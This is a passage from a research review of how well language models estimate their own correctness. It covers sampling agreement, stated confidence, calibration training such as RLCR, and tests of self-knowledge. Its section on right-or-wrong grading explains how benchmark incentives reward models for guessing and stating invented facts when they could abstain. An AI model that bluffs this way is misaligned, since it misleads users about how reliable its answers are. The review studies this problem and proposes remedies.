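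For each passage, the researchers then had GPT-3 write 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1. In the most successful version of the method, ChatGPT saw one sentence from the original passage and one of the new passages, and answered whether the passage supported the sentence. "Yes" counted as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The score of sentence $i$ is the average over the $N = 20$ new passages:

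$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

If five of the 20 passages support a sentence and 15 do not, the sentence scores 0.75, which suggests that the model made it up.

Manakul and colleagues measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, averaged over strict and lenient cut-offs. Flagging at random would score 73%, because 73% of the sentences contained errors. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4%, compared with 83.2% for the average of GPT-3's token probabilities. A harder test was to find the seriously wrong sentences in passages that were not invented throughout. On this test, SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2%, token probabilities 38.9% and random flagging 29.7%. When ChatGPT compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples, the score on the harder test rose to 65.3%.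 Fresh samples are therefore a poorer check than a reliable source, but they are useful when no such source is available.

Free text also makes it hard to decide what counts as agreement. If a sentence contains a true but obscure detail that the other passages leave out, ChatGPT may answer "No" just as it would for a contradiction. Another version of SelfCheckGPT used a smaller classifier that considered only whether the passages supported or contradicted the sentence. It scored 92.5% on the main test and took less computing power to run. Either way, a second model has to judge whether two texts agree, and it can be wrong. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) limited its study of consistency to multiple-choice questions partly for this reason.

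### How the signal grows with more samples

Agreement among a few samples is a coarse measure. Two samples can only show 50% or 100%. If a model gives its favourite answer with true probability $a$, the typical error in estimating $a$ from $m$ samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}}$$

For $a = 0.7$, the standard error is about 20 percentage points with five samples and 7 with forty. Halving it takes four times as many samples.

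*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement against stated confidence on 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice, using three open reasoning models and up to eight samples per question. When there were several samples, stated confidence was averaged over those that gave the majority answer. The paper also tests a combined estimate, the plain average of agreement and stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC of each.

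| Subjects | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 | Agreement, 2 | Agreement, 8 | Combined, 2 | Combined, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

On average, agreement did worse than stated confidence in all three groups, even with eight samples. This is evidence against the strong version of the view, that comparing answers is better than asking the model. But with eight samples, agreement did better on competition mathematics (0.900 to 0.817, on only 60 problems) and law (0.668 to 0.594), and slightly better in physics and engineering.

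Combining agreement with stated confidence helped more than adding samples. Two samples with the combined estimate beat eight samples with either signal alone, and the exact weighting hardly mattered. This is probably because each signal separates answers that the other leaves tied. Agreement between two samples sorts questions into only two groups, and stated confidence can rank the answers within each group. Stated confidence also produces ties. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on mathematics problems. The models gave a confidence below 50% on fewer than 5% of their answers, and their wrong answers also clustered at high values.

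*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared three signals on GPT-4.1 mini's majority answers to 50 graduate-level science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, these differences are too small to show which signal predicts correctness best.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

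Suppose a model gives one wrong answer in 70% of samples, the right answer in 20%, and other answers in the remaining 10%. The wrong answer is the majority answer 84% of the time with five samples and 98% of the time with 25. Taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of how often the model gives that answer, but doesn't measure how likely the answer is to be right.

Ding's main study shows how common this can be. In a graduate course, 53 participants collected 265,000 samples from models in the GPT-4.1 family, 50 for each question they were assigned. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was no less accurate, but it reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those.

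GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model that does not reason at length before answering, and a few of the questions may have had faulty answer keys. However, Ding found a similar pattern in a small check of newer models on 48 of the questions. When agreement was at least 80%, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Some of the agreement between repeated answers comes from the layout of the question. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer on 48 questions fell from 50% to 29%, though the margins of error were wide. Samples that all use the same layout can agree on a letter more than on the answer it labels, so it makes sense to vary the layout between samples.

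Varying the prompt does not expose every error. Ganesh and colleagues describe a question about treating a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. The base model Llama 3 8B changed its choice of drug when the options were reordered. The version trained as an assistant chose tetracycline every time, which has known risks in pregnancy. A doctor comparing the answers would see a reason to doubt the base model but not the assistant version. Ganesh and colleagues concluded that existing methods for detecting invented facts mostly measure consistency, not correctness.

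Reasoning makes repeated errors more likely. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else about the model. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, this is

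$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If six wrong samples split four to two between two answers, $C$ is (12 + 2)/30, or about 0.47. Turning on reasoning raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons, which covered five sets of questions for each of the two models. For the larger model on the MATH-500 problems, the average rose from 0.297 to 0.487.

Reasoning also made errors much rarer, as the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Agreement between samples remained a good signal of correctness overall. The larger model's AUROC was 0.939 on MATH-500 and 0.830 on the other tests with reasoning on, compared with 0.956 and 0.893 with reasoning off. But agreement is weak at detecting errors that all samples share. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues of semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning and measures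 how widely they spread across the groups. Its AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples but 0.46, worse than guessing, for errors that all fifteen samples repeated.

Althoubi tested giving more weight to confident samples in 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. A signal can have a high AUROC because it separates easy questions from hard ones, yet not help in choosing between two answers to the same question. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) offers a more promising signal, which is whether the model reaches the same answer again when it restarts from part of a solution. The model reached right answers again more often than wrong ones. In 15 of 20 tests, this signal separated right from wrong answers to the same question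 better than the competing methods did, typically with an AUROC of about 0.7.

Another option is to ask several different models, but they often share mistakes too. In Ding's check, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of 14 questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one to trust.

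*Odds Law* includes a formula for this loss. If the correlation between any two voters is $\gamma$, then $n$ voters are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. At $\gamma = 0.2$, fifteen models are worth about four, and no number of models is worth more than five.

### Cost, and tasks that can't be repeated

Each sample repeats the whole job, so eight samples cost about eight times as much as one. Running them at the same time reduces the wait but doesn't save money. Comparing the samples is also expensive. An average passage in the SelfCheckGPT study had eight sentences, so comparing each sentence with 20 sampled passages took 160 calls to ChatGPT, in addition to generating those 20 passages.

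Developers can reduce the computation needed to compare answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that five or ten samples gave most of the improvement in accuracy, and the results of Del and colleagues suggest stopping at two if stated confidence is also available. A program can also stop sampling once a clear majority appears. In a simulation on Ding's data, this took 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate. Stopping early saves this many samples because many questions are either easy for a given model or beyond its ability. When Wang, Luo and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from a model, 61% of the answers belonged to questions it got right every time or never. Developers can also train a model to predict how much its answers would agree, which avoids the repeated runs.

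Sampling is least suitable for agents whose actions have lasting effects. An agent can't send the same payment ten times to see whether the attempts agree, and once it has deleted a customer's files, a second attempt starts without them. It could sample several plans before acting, or practise in a copy of the system. But ten matching plans may all rely on the same wrong account number, and a copy can't reproduce how a customer or a colleague will respond. Even when a long task is harmless, repeating it to decide whether to attempt it would take more computation than doing it once.

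## The case that training hides what models know and can also bring it out

Asking a model for its confidence takes far less work than repeating the whole job, but the number it gives is often uninformative. A third group of researchers attributes this to training. They think models have useful information about their chances of being right, and that the incentives in training determine whether it appears in the output. If so, developers who have hidden this information with one kind of training could recover it with another.

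### How post-training distorts the probabilities

Under the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, training penalizes a base model whenever its probabilities are too high or too low. Post-training usually adds reinforcement learning, in which a program draws answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answers directly.

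Xie and colleagues argue that this kind of training pushes probabilities to extremes. For example, suppose that a group of questions look alike to a model, and that its favourite answer is right on 60% of them and its second choice on the other 40%. If a right answer earns one point and the model gives its favourite with probability $q$, the expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. A model trained to predict text would do best to put 60% on the favourite, but a model trained for reward does best to give it every time. Its token probability then approaches 100%, as does its sample agreement, while its accuracy on these questions is only 60%.

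The same problem affects direct preference optimization, a method that takes less compute and uses pairs of better and worse answers. The training depends only on how probable the better answer is relative to the worse one, so it doesn't keep the probability of either answer close to how often that answer is right.

To test this account, Xie and colleagues took the open model Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways, using the same data on seven tests. More reinforcement learning or preference optimization made its confidence less reliable. Supervised fine-tuning, which goes back to predicting the text of good answers, raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. The improvement may be smaller on other tests, because the training data included practice at judging answers on these seven, although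 the other two methods included the same practice and did not help.

The choice of text also mattered. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when the researchers used the solutions supplied with the problems, but rose to 94.6% when they used the model's own correct solutions.

An earlier experiment suggests that the distortion can be simple enough to undo without any training. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a version of their model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities for lettered options were badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 99% to about 86%, and one of 90% to about 71%.

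Raising the temperature doesn't change which option the model ranks first and adds no information about the question, so the information needed for good calibration must have survived the training. One setting worked for all three tests, which also suggests that RLHF had acted much like a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues pointed to a similar result on gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. However, they warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could repair. Reinforcement learning has since become central to the training of reasoning models, so the 2022 result may not hold for them.

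### Stated confidence as a substitute

The temperature fix requires token probabilities, which companies often withhold. These probabilities are also harder to interpret in a reasoning model, which typically reaches an answer in its reasoning and then copies it out with probability close to 1. Having the model state its confidence avoids both problems. Kadavath and colleagues mention 2022 work by Lin and colleagues that trained models to express their confidence about arithmetic in words. Later work pointed out limits of simply asking models for their confidence. According to Xie and colleagues, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed that RLHF makes models systematically overconfident. Xiong and colleagues (2024) distinguished between how well stated confidence matches accuracy and how well it identifies failures.

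Without special training, a model's stated confidence can be almost unrelated to its accuracy. Yax and colleagues asked ten open models how likely they were to answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. The average correlation between the models' stated chances and their actual accuracy was 0.04.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. After training, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that wrote "100%" beside every answer would get the same scores, since it would be wrong 37% of the time and its confidence would never vary. On six other sets of questions, where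 accuracy was 53.9%, the ECE and Brier score were both 0.46 and the AUROC was again 0.50.

The base model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.54 on HotpotQA, so training had little useful signal to remove. The trained model's token probabilities are better evidence of hidden information. The average probability of the tokens in its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, although it was so high overall that its ECE was 0.36. These probabilities could help separate right answers from wrong ones, but none of that information appeared in the model's stated confidence.

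### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many models also answer questions when they would do better to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn. Comparing the replies shows that the model was guessing, though each one alone looked like a fact.

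The paper, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has seldom or never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to invent at least 20% of birthdays. Good calibration doesn't prevent this. A model that correctly gives each of 365 dates a tiny probability will still almost certainly be wrong if it has to name one.

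Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues say the obstacle is that developers compete on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide such a reply might still score lower than a decent answer containing invented facts.

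Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and has no idea about the other 40. If it guesses on those 40, it gets about 10 right and scores about 70. If it abstains, it scores 60 and ranks lower, although it makes no errors and guessing would produce about 30.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for errors that depends on a confidence threshold $t$, which the instructions would announce. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering beats abstaining when

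$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above the threshold. The penalty for an error is one point at $t = 0.5$, three at $t = 0.75$ and nine at $t = 0.9$. (For $t = 0.75$ the paper mistakenly prints two, which is the penalty at $t = 2/3$.) With a penalty of three, the guessing model in the example scores 70 − 90 = −20, while the one that abstains still scores 60.

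Some exams for people have used such penalties, including India's engineering entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want them in the leading tests of AI models, because they expect developers to mostly ignore a separate test for invented facts. They also want each question to state the threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains will do better under some penalties, and one that rarely abstains will do better under others. If the threshold is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. Researchers can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to give its confidence as a number.

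OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, concludes that invented answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. That is true in principle, but the model first has to recognise its uncertainty, and the paper leaves open whether existing models are behaviourally calibrated. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, a co-author of the paper, describes the work as entirely theoretical. The paper's proof that guessing scores better than abstaining under right-or-wrong grading is sound, but the paper does not measure how much of the guessing in today's models comes from the tests.

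The grading argument also explains guessing better than it explains overstated confidence. If only the answer earns points, a model gets the same score whether it states 100% confidence or 30%, so the grading neither encourages nor corrects the higher number. To make the stated confidence informative, developers have to make the reward depend on it.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues did this with a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, answers, and then states its confidence $q$. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

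$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The first term rewards correctness, and the second is the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. At first sight, a model might be able to exploit this by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which makes the Brier penalty zero. The expected reward shows why this doesn't pay. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, then

$$E[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

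For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model states its confidence honestly, $q = p$, and it then equals $p^2$. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but 0.20 if it states 100%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

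Not every proper scoring rule would work here. Under the logarithmic penalty used to train P(IK), a model that honestly reported 50% confidence would earn 0.5 on average for correctness and lose about 0.69, for a total of −0.19. It would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn zero. Damani and colleagues proved that the Brier penalty avoids this problem, as do other proper scoring rules whose penalties are suitably limited.

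RLCR is closely related to the threshold rule. Multiplying the threshold scores by $1-t$ does not change which choice is best, and makes a right answer worth $1-t$ and a wrong one $-t$. A model with confidence $q$ should answer at every threshold below $q$. Adding up its scores over all thresholds and doubling the result gives

$$2\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = 2q - q^2, \qquad -2\int_0^q t\,dt = -q^2$$

for right and wrong answers respectively. These are exactly the rewards in RLCR. Training with RLCR is therefore equivalent to grading the model at every threshold at once, and users can choose their own threshold afterwards.

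The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question normally comes with two relevant paragraphs, and they removed one or both from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training for correctness. One row adds a separate model trained to judge the answers, which takes much more compute because it requires training and running two large models. "Other tests" is the average over six sets of questions not used in training.

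| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other tests | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Discrimination also improved, and most of that improvement carried over to the other tests. Calibration carried over less well, as it had with P(IK), and an ECE of 0.21 is still large. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, ECE was 0.26 after training for correctness and 0.10 after RLCR.

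The Brier score on HotpotQA is less impressive. RLCR scored 0.21, while an equally accurate model that gave every answer 62% confidence would score about 0.24. Most of the improvement therefore came from setting the right overall level of confidence, and less from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result on factual questions, using a reward of $2q - q^2$ for right answers and $-q^2$ for wrong ones, which is equivalent to the RLCR reward. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Giving every answer a confidence of 36% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.23, so the model had learned to distinguish answers that were more likely to be right from those that were less likely. The share of its errors that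 came with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

Guo and colleagues also looked inside the model for the source of the improvement. Before training, the model's late layers steered towards a high number for right and wrong answers alike. Afterwards, they steered towards a low number for many of the wrong ones. The model's internal representations had otherwise changed little. Guo and colleagues concluded that the training had sharpened a confidence signal that already existed, as this view predicts. This evidence is suggestive, but it can't rule out that the model also learned something new about its answers.

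The same researchers trained another version to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. Leaving out the marker therefore gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is above about 57%, since that is when $5p - 2(1-p) > 3.5p$. In a system that used the marker to decide when to look up documents, training raised the share of wrong answers that led to a search from 15.1% to 88.2%. Because the marker appears before the model commits to an answer, it can help prevent a mistake rather than only warn about it, as a number at the end does.

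### Better targets and a wider range of numbers

Later work has tried to fix two weaknesses of RLCR. One is that it trains only a single confidence estimate, given after the answer. In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues train the model to state its confidence both before it reasons and after it answers. They score the first estimate against the share of right answers among several attempts at the question, and the second against whether this particular answer is right.

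Suppose again that a model solves a problem in seven of ten attempts. The target for its estimate before answering is 70% every time. Scoring that estimate against each outcome would also favour 70% in the long run, but the signal would be noisier because the target would jump between 0% and 100%. The wrong target does more harm when the model estimates after answering. If the target for this later estimate were 70% for all ten attempts, the model would learn to ignore a visible mistake in its working.

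With CALIBER, a 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE 52.5% lower on a set of mathematics problems than with the best competing method that uses one estimate. It also had the best Brier score and AUROC, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the highest. On two of three unfamiliar tests, CALIBER had the best ECE and Brier score. Finlay and colleagues adapted the competing methods to a common training setup, which makes the comparison fairer, but the original methods might have done better in their own setups.

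The other weakness is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually states. As the comparison of repeated answers showed, untrained models rarely state a confidence below 50%. Wang, Luo and colleagues worked out what this does to training. If the model states the number $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push on that number's score $\eta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

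where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating that number and $J$ is the average reward over all the numbers the model might state. If 40% would be the honest reply but the model states it once in a thousand attempts, the push towards it is a thousandth of the difference in reward. The model learns very slowly to say what it almost never says.

When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly switched between a few confidence values. On a harder test, its success rate was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues, by contrast, found that AUROC improved on HotpotQA. One possible reason is that missing paragraphs gave their model a visible cue to be less confident, though that would not explain why discrimination also improved on other tests.

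CalibSFT, the proposed remedy, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The researchers draw 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the success rate is 70%, right answers get a target of 85% and wrong ones 35%. The average target is still 70%, so the model does not learn to state confidence that is too high or too low overall. The researchers choose equal numbers of answers for each target so that low confidence is no longer rare. The model learns to state the target for all the answers but learns the reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't pick up mistakes.

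Starting with CalibSFT reduced calibration error and improved discrimination across 16 tests and five methods of reinforcement learning, while keeping accuracy about the same. However, Damani and colleagues found a drawback when they added a round of supervised training to RLCR on mathematics, using explanations of uncertainty written by another model. This gave the best calibration but markedly reduced accuracy on unfamiliar tests.

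### What models learn from predicting their own accuracy

The main objection to this view is that a model may pass calibration tests without learning to recognise its mistakes. Yax and colleagues trained their ten models to predict their accuracy before answering, much as in P(IK) training, and examined what the models had learned. They used questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, held out some topics for testing, and had the models answer without reasoning. On the held-out topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, which looks like a clear success.

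They then compared the trained confidence with two properties of the model's answers. One was accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was how far the model concentrated its probability on a single option, right or wrong. For a question with $M$ options and probabilities $p_j$, they measured this by

$$\text{concentration} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}$$

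The result is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model assigns all its probability to one of them. It closely resembles sample agreement, because a model that concentrates its probability on one option will choose that option in nearly every sample.

Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. The concentration is about 0.88 whichever option is correct, but the accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong. An estimate that tracks concentration will therefore be equally high in both cases.

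On held-out arithmetic, the trained Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84). On held-out medical topics, it correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was highly confident on many medical questions that it reliably got wrong. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing, even though its accuracy on some questions was close to zero.

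The difference seems to depend on how similar a question is to the training data. The held-out arithmetic problems were between the easy and hard training problems in difficulty, while a held-out medical topic such as ophthalmology was a separate subject. After training on arithmetic, models' confidence followed accuracy on other arithmetic problems but followed concentration on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence followed accuracy less and concentration more as the questions became less similar to the training data. The models also learned to follow concentration early in training and accuracy only later.

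Yax and colleagues interpret these as two kinds of self-assessment. Concentration is a property of the model's own state and is available for any question. Accuracy on a familiar topic is something the model learns from its record, as an outside observer could. A false belief can be as firm as a true one, especially if the training text repeats the error, so the model's state may not distinguish the two. The model's record can reveal false beliefs, but only on questions like those it has practised on.

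The training is still useful despite this serious limit. Its correlation with accuracy on unfamiliar medical topics is high, at 0.81, because a competent model that strongly favours one option is usually right. The training also lets the model estimate in advance how concentrated its answers would be, without drawing repeated answers. Outside the trained subjects, this provides something close to sample agreement with much less compute, but it misses many of the same errors.

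The experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, so a large reasoning model might do better. Written reasoning gives the model more to inspect, and an estimate made after the answer can take account of a contradiction or a failed check. But better incentives can't supply information that the model lacks. Suppose 90% of the answers it is most confident in on a new subject are right, and it has no way to tell which are wrong. Its confidence in each should then be 90%, and stating that figure for all of them, including the wrong ones, maximizes its expected reward.

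## The case that models judge how hard a question is, not what they themselves know

An estimate can be accurate without containing information about the model that gives it. On the arithmetic problems in the P(IK) experiments, for example, a model could predict its results well from the size of the numbers alone. In other subjects, it could use what it learned from its training text about which questions are hard in general, because it will usually fail the questions that most models fail.

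If models are judging how hard a question is, much of the evidence for self-knowledge has a simpler explanation. Calibration and AUROC measure how well estimates match results, whatever the estimates are based on. Even the jump in P(IK) when researchers added an article about the rodeo hall of fame to the prompt is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the article would have helped any model. Probes have the same weakness, because a model's activations contain information about the question, such as its subject and type, as well as about the model (*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, 2025).

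Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, give direct evidence that signs of confidence reflect general difficulty. They measured the difficulty of competition mathematics problems by the share of other models that got them wrong. They looked only at problems that the model being tested had solved, so its own failures could not explain the result. Even then, a model's answers varied more under rewording when more of the other models had got the problem wrong. The average rank correlation was 0.42 on one set of problems and 0.55 on another.

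### Letting another model make the prediction

To separate self-knowledge from a sense of difficulty, researchers can have a second model make the same prediction. If model A knows something about itself that the question doesn't reveal, it should predict its own results better than model B can. A single comparison isn't enough, because B may simply be a better or worse judge of everything. Each model therefore has to predict both. If $S_{XY}$ is the AUROC when model X predicts whether model Y is right, the average self-advantage is

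$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(S_{AA} - S_{BA}) + (S_{BB} - S_{AB})\bigr]$$

Suppose model B scores 0.80 on A's answers and 0.75 on its own, while model A scores 0.75 on its own answers and 0.70 on B's. B is the better judge of both sets of answers, but the self-advantage is zero because the models' scores average 0.75 both on their own answers and on each other's.

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2022 with two identically designed 12-billion-parameter models. They trained one on four repetitions of a high-quality collection of text, and the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained both on trivia questions to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, from the question alone.

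The two models got many of the same questions right, so the researchers compared their confidence on the questions that only one of them got right. On the 650 that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model was more confident on the questions it could answer, but only by five to seven percentage points, so it had only a slight idea of which ones it would get right. All four averages were between 0.40 and 0.48, which suggests that both models treated these as fairly hard questions.

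In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained each of two models, A and B, to predict the other's results as well as its own. For A's results, the AUROC was 0.863 whichever model they started from. For B's results, it was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A. On average, models predicted their own results better than the other model did by about 0.013. They called these findings mixed but encouraging.

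### Larger models do no better

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the cross-training with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They gave the predictor only the question in one version, and both the question and the answer in the other. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Predictor | Qwen's results, question only | Llama's results, question only | Qwen's results, with answer | Llama's results, with answer |
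|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

When the answers were visible, Qwen judged whether Llama's answers were correct far better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject, since it got 83.5% of the exam right and Llama got 78.3%. A model that knows the right answer can use it to check another model's answer. When the researchers removed the answers to take away this advantage, the two models predicted Llama's correctness about equally well.

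In the accuracy figures used to illustrate the result, Llama correctly predicted 77.6% of its own results, and Qwen correctly predicted 78.2% of Llama's. These figures show little by themselves, because always predicting that Llama would succeed would be right about 78% of the time. The AUROC figures are better evidence. The average self-advantage was about 0.01 with the question only, as small as in 2022, and about −0.02 with the answer.

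Training might have overwritten any self-knowledge the models had, so Xiao and colleagues also had five smaller models judge their own and one another's answers without that training. The average AUROC was 0.685 when models judged themselves and 0.694 when they judged others. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models, though it judged itself least well. On Gemma3-4B's answers, Gemma3-4B itself scored 0.587 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.822.

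Training models to predict themselves doesn't seem to give them a reliable advantage over other models either. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour, including how likely they were to answer correctly. The models improved overall but did not consistently predict themselves better than other models could.

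Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, make the sceptical case with newer models. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer "yes" or "no" to whether they could solve each problem in six sets, and compared the models in pairs. If the replies reflected each model's own ability, a model that answered "yes" should have done better than one that answered "no" to the same problem. The average rank correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in results was only 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.072 on one set of mathematics problems.

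Even these small correlations mostly disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy. The exception was the mathematics set, where reasoning models had often worked out the problem before saying whether they could solve it, so their replies were not true advance estimates.

In seven further comparisons, one model answered the same yes-or-no question 20 times, and the share of "yes" replies served as its estimate. The average of all the models' single replies predicted that model's results better in six cases. For GPT-4o on mathematics, for example, the AUROC was 0.742 for the average and 0.630 for the model's own estimate. In the seventh case, the model's own estimate was better by 0.002. Averaging over different models helps by cancelling their individual biases, but a model with good private information should still have beaten the average more often.

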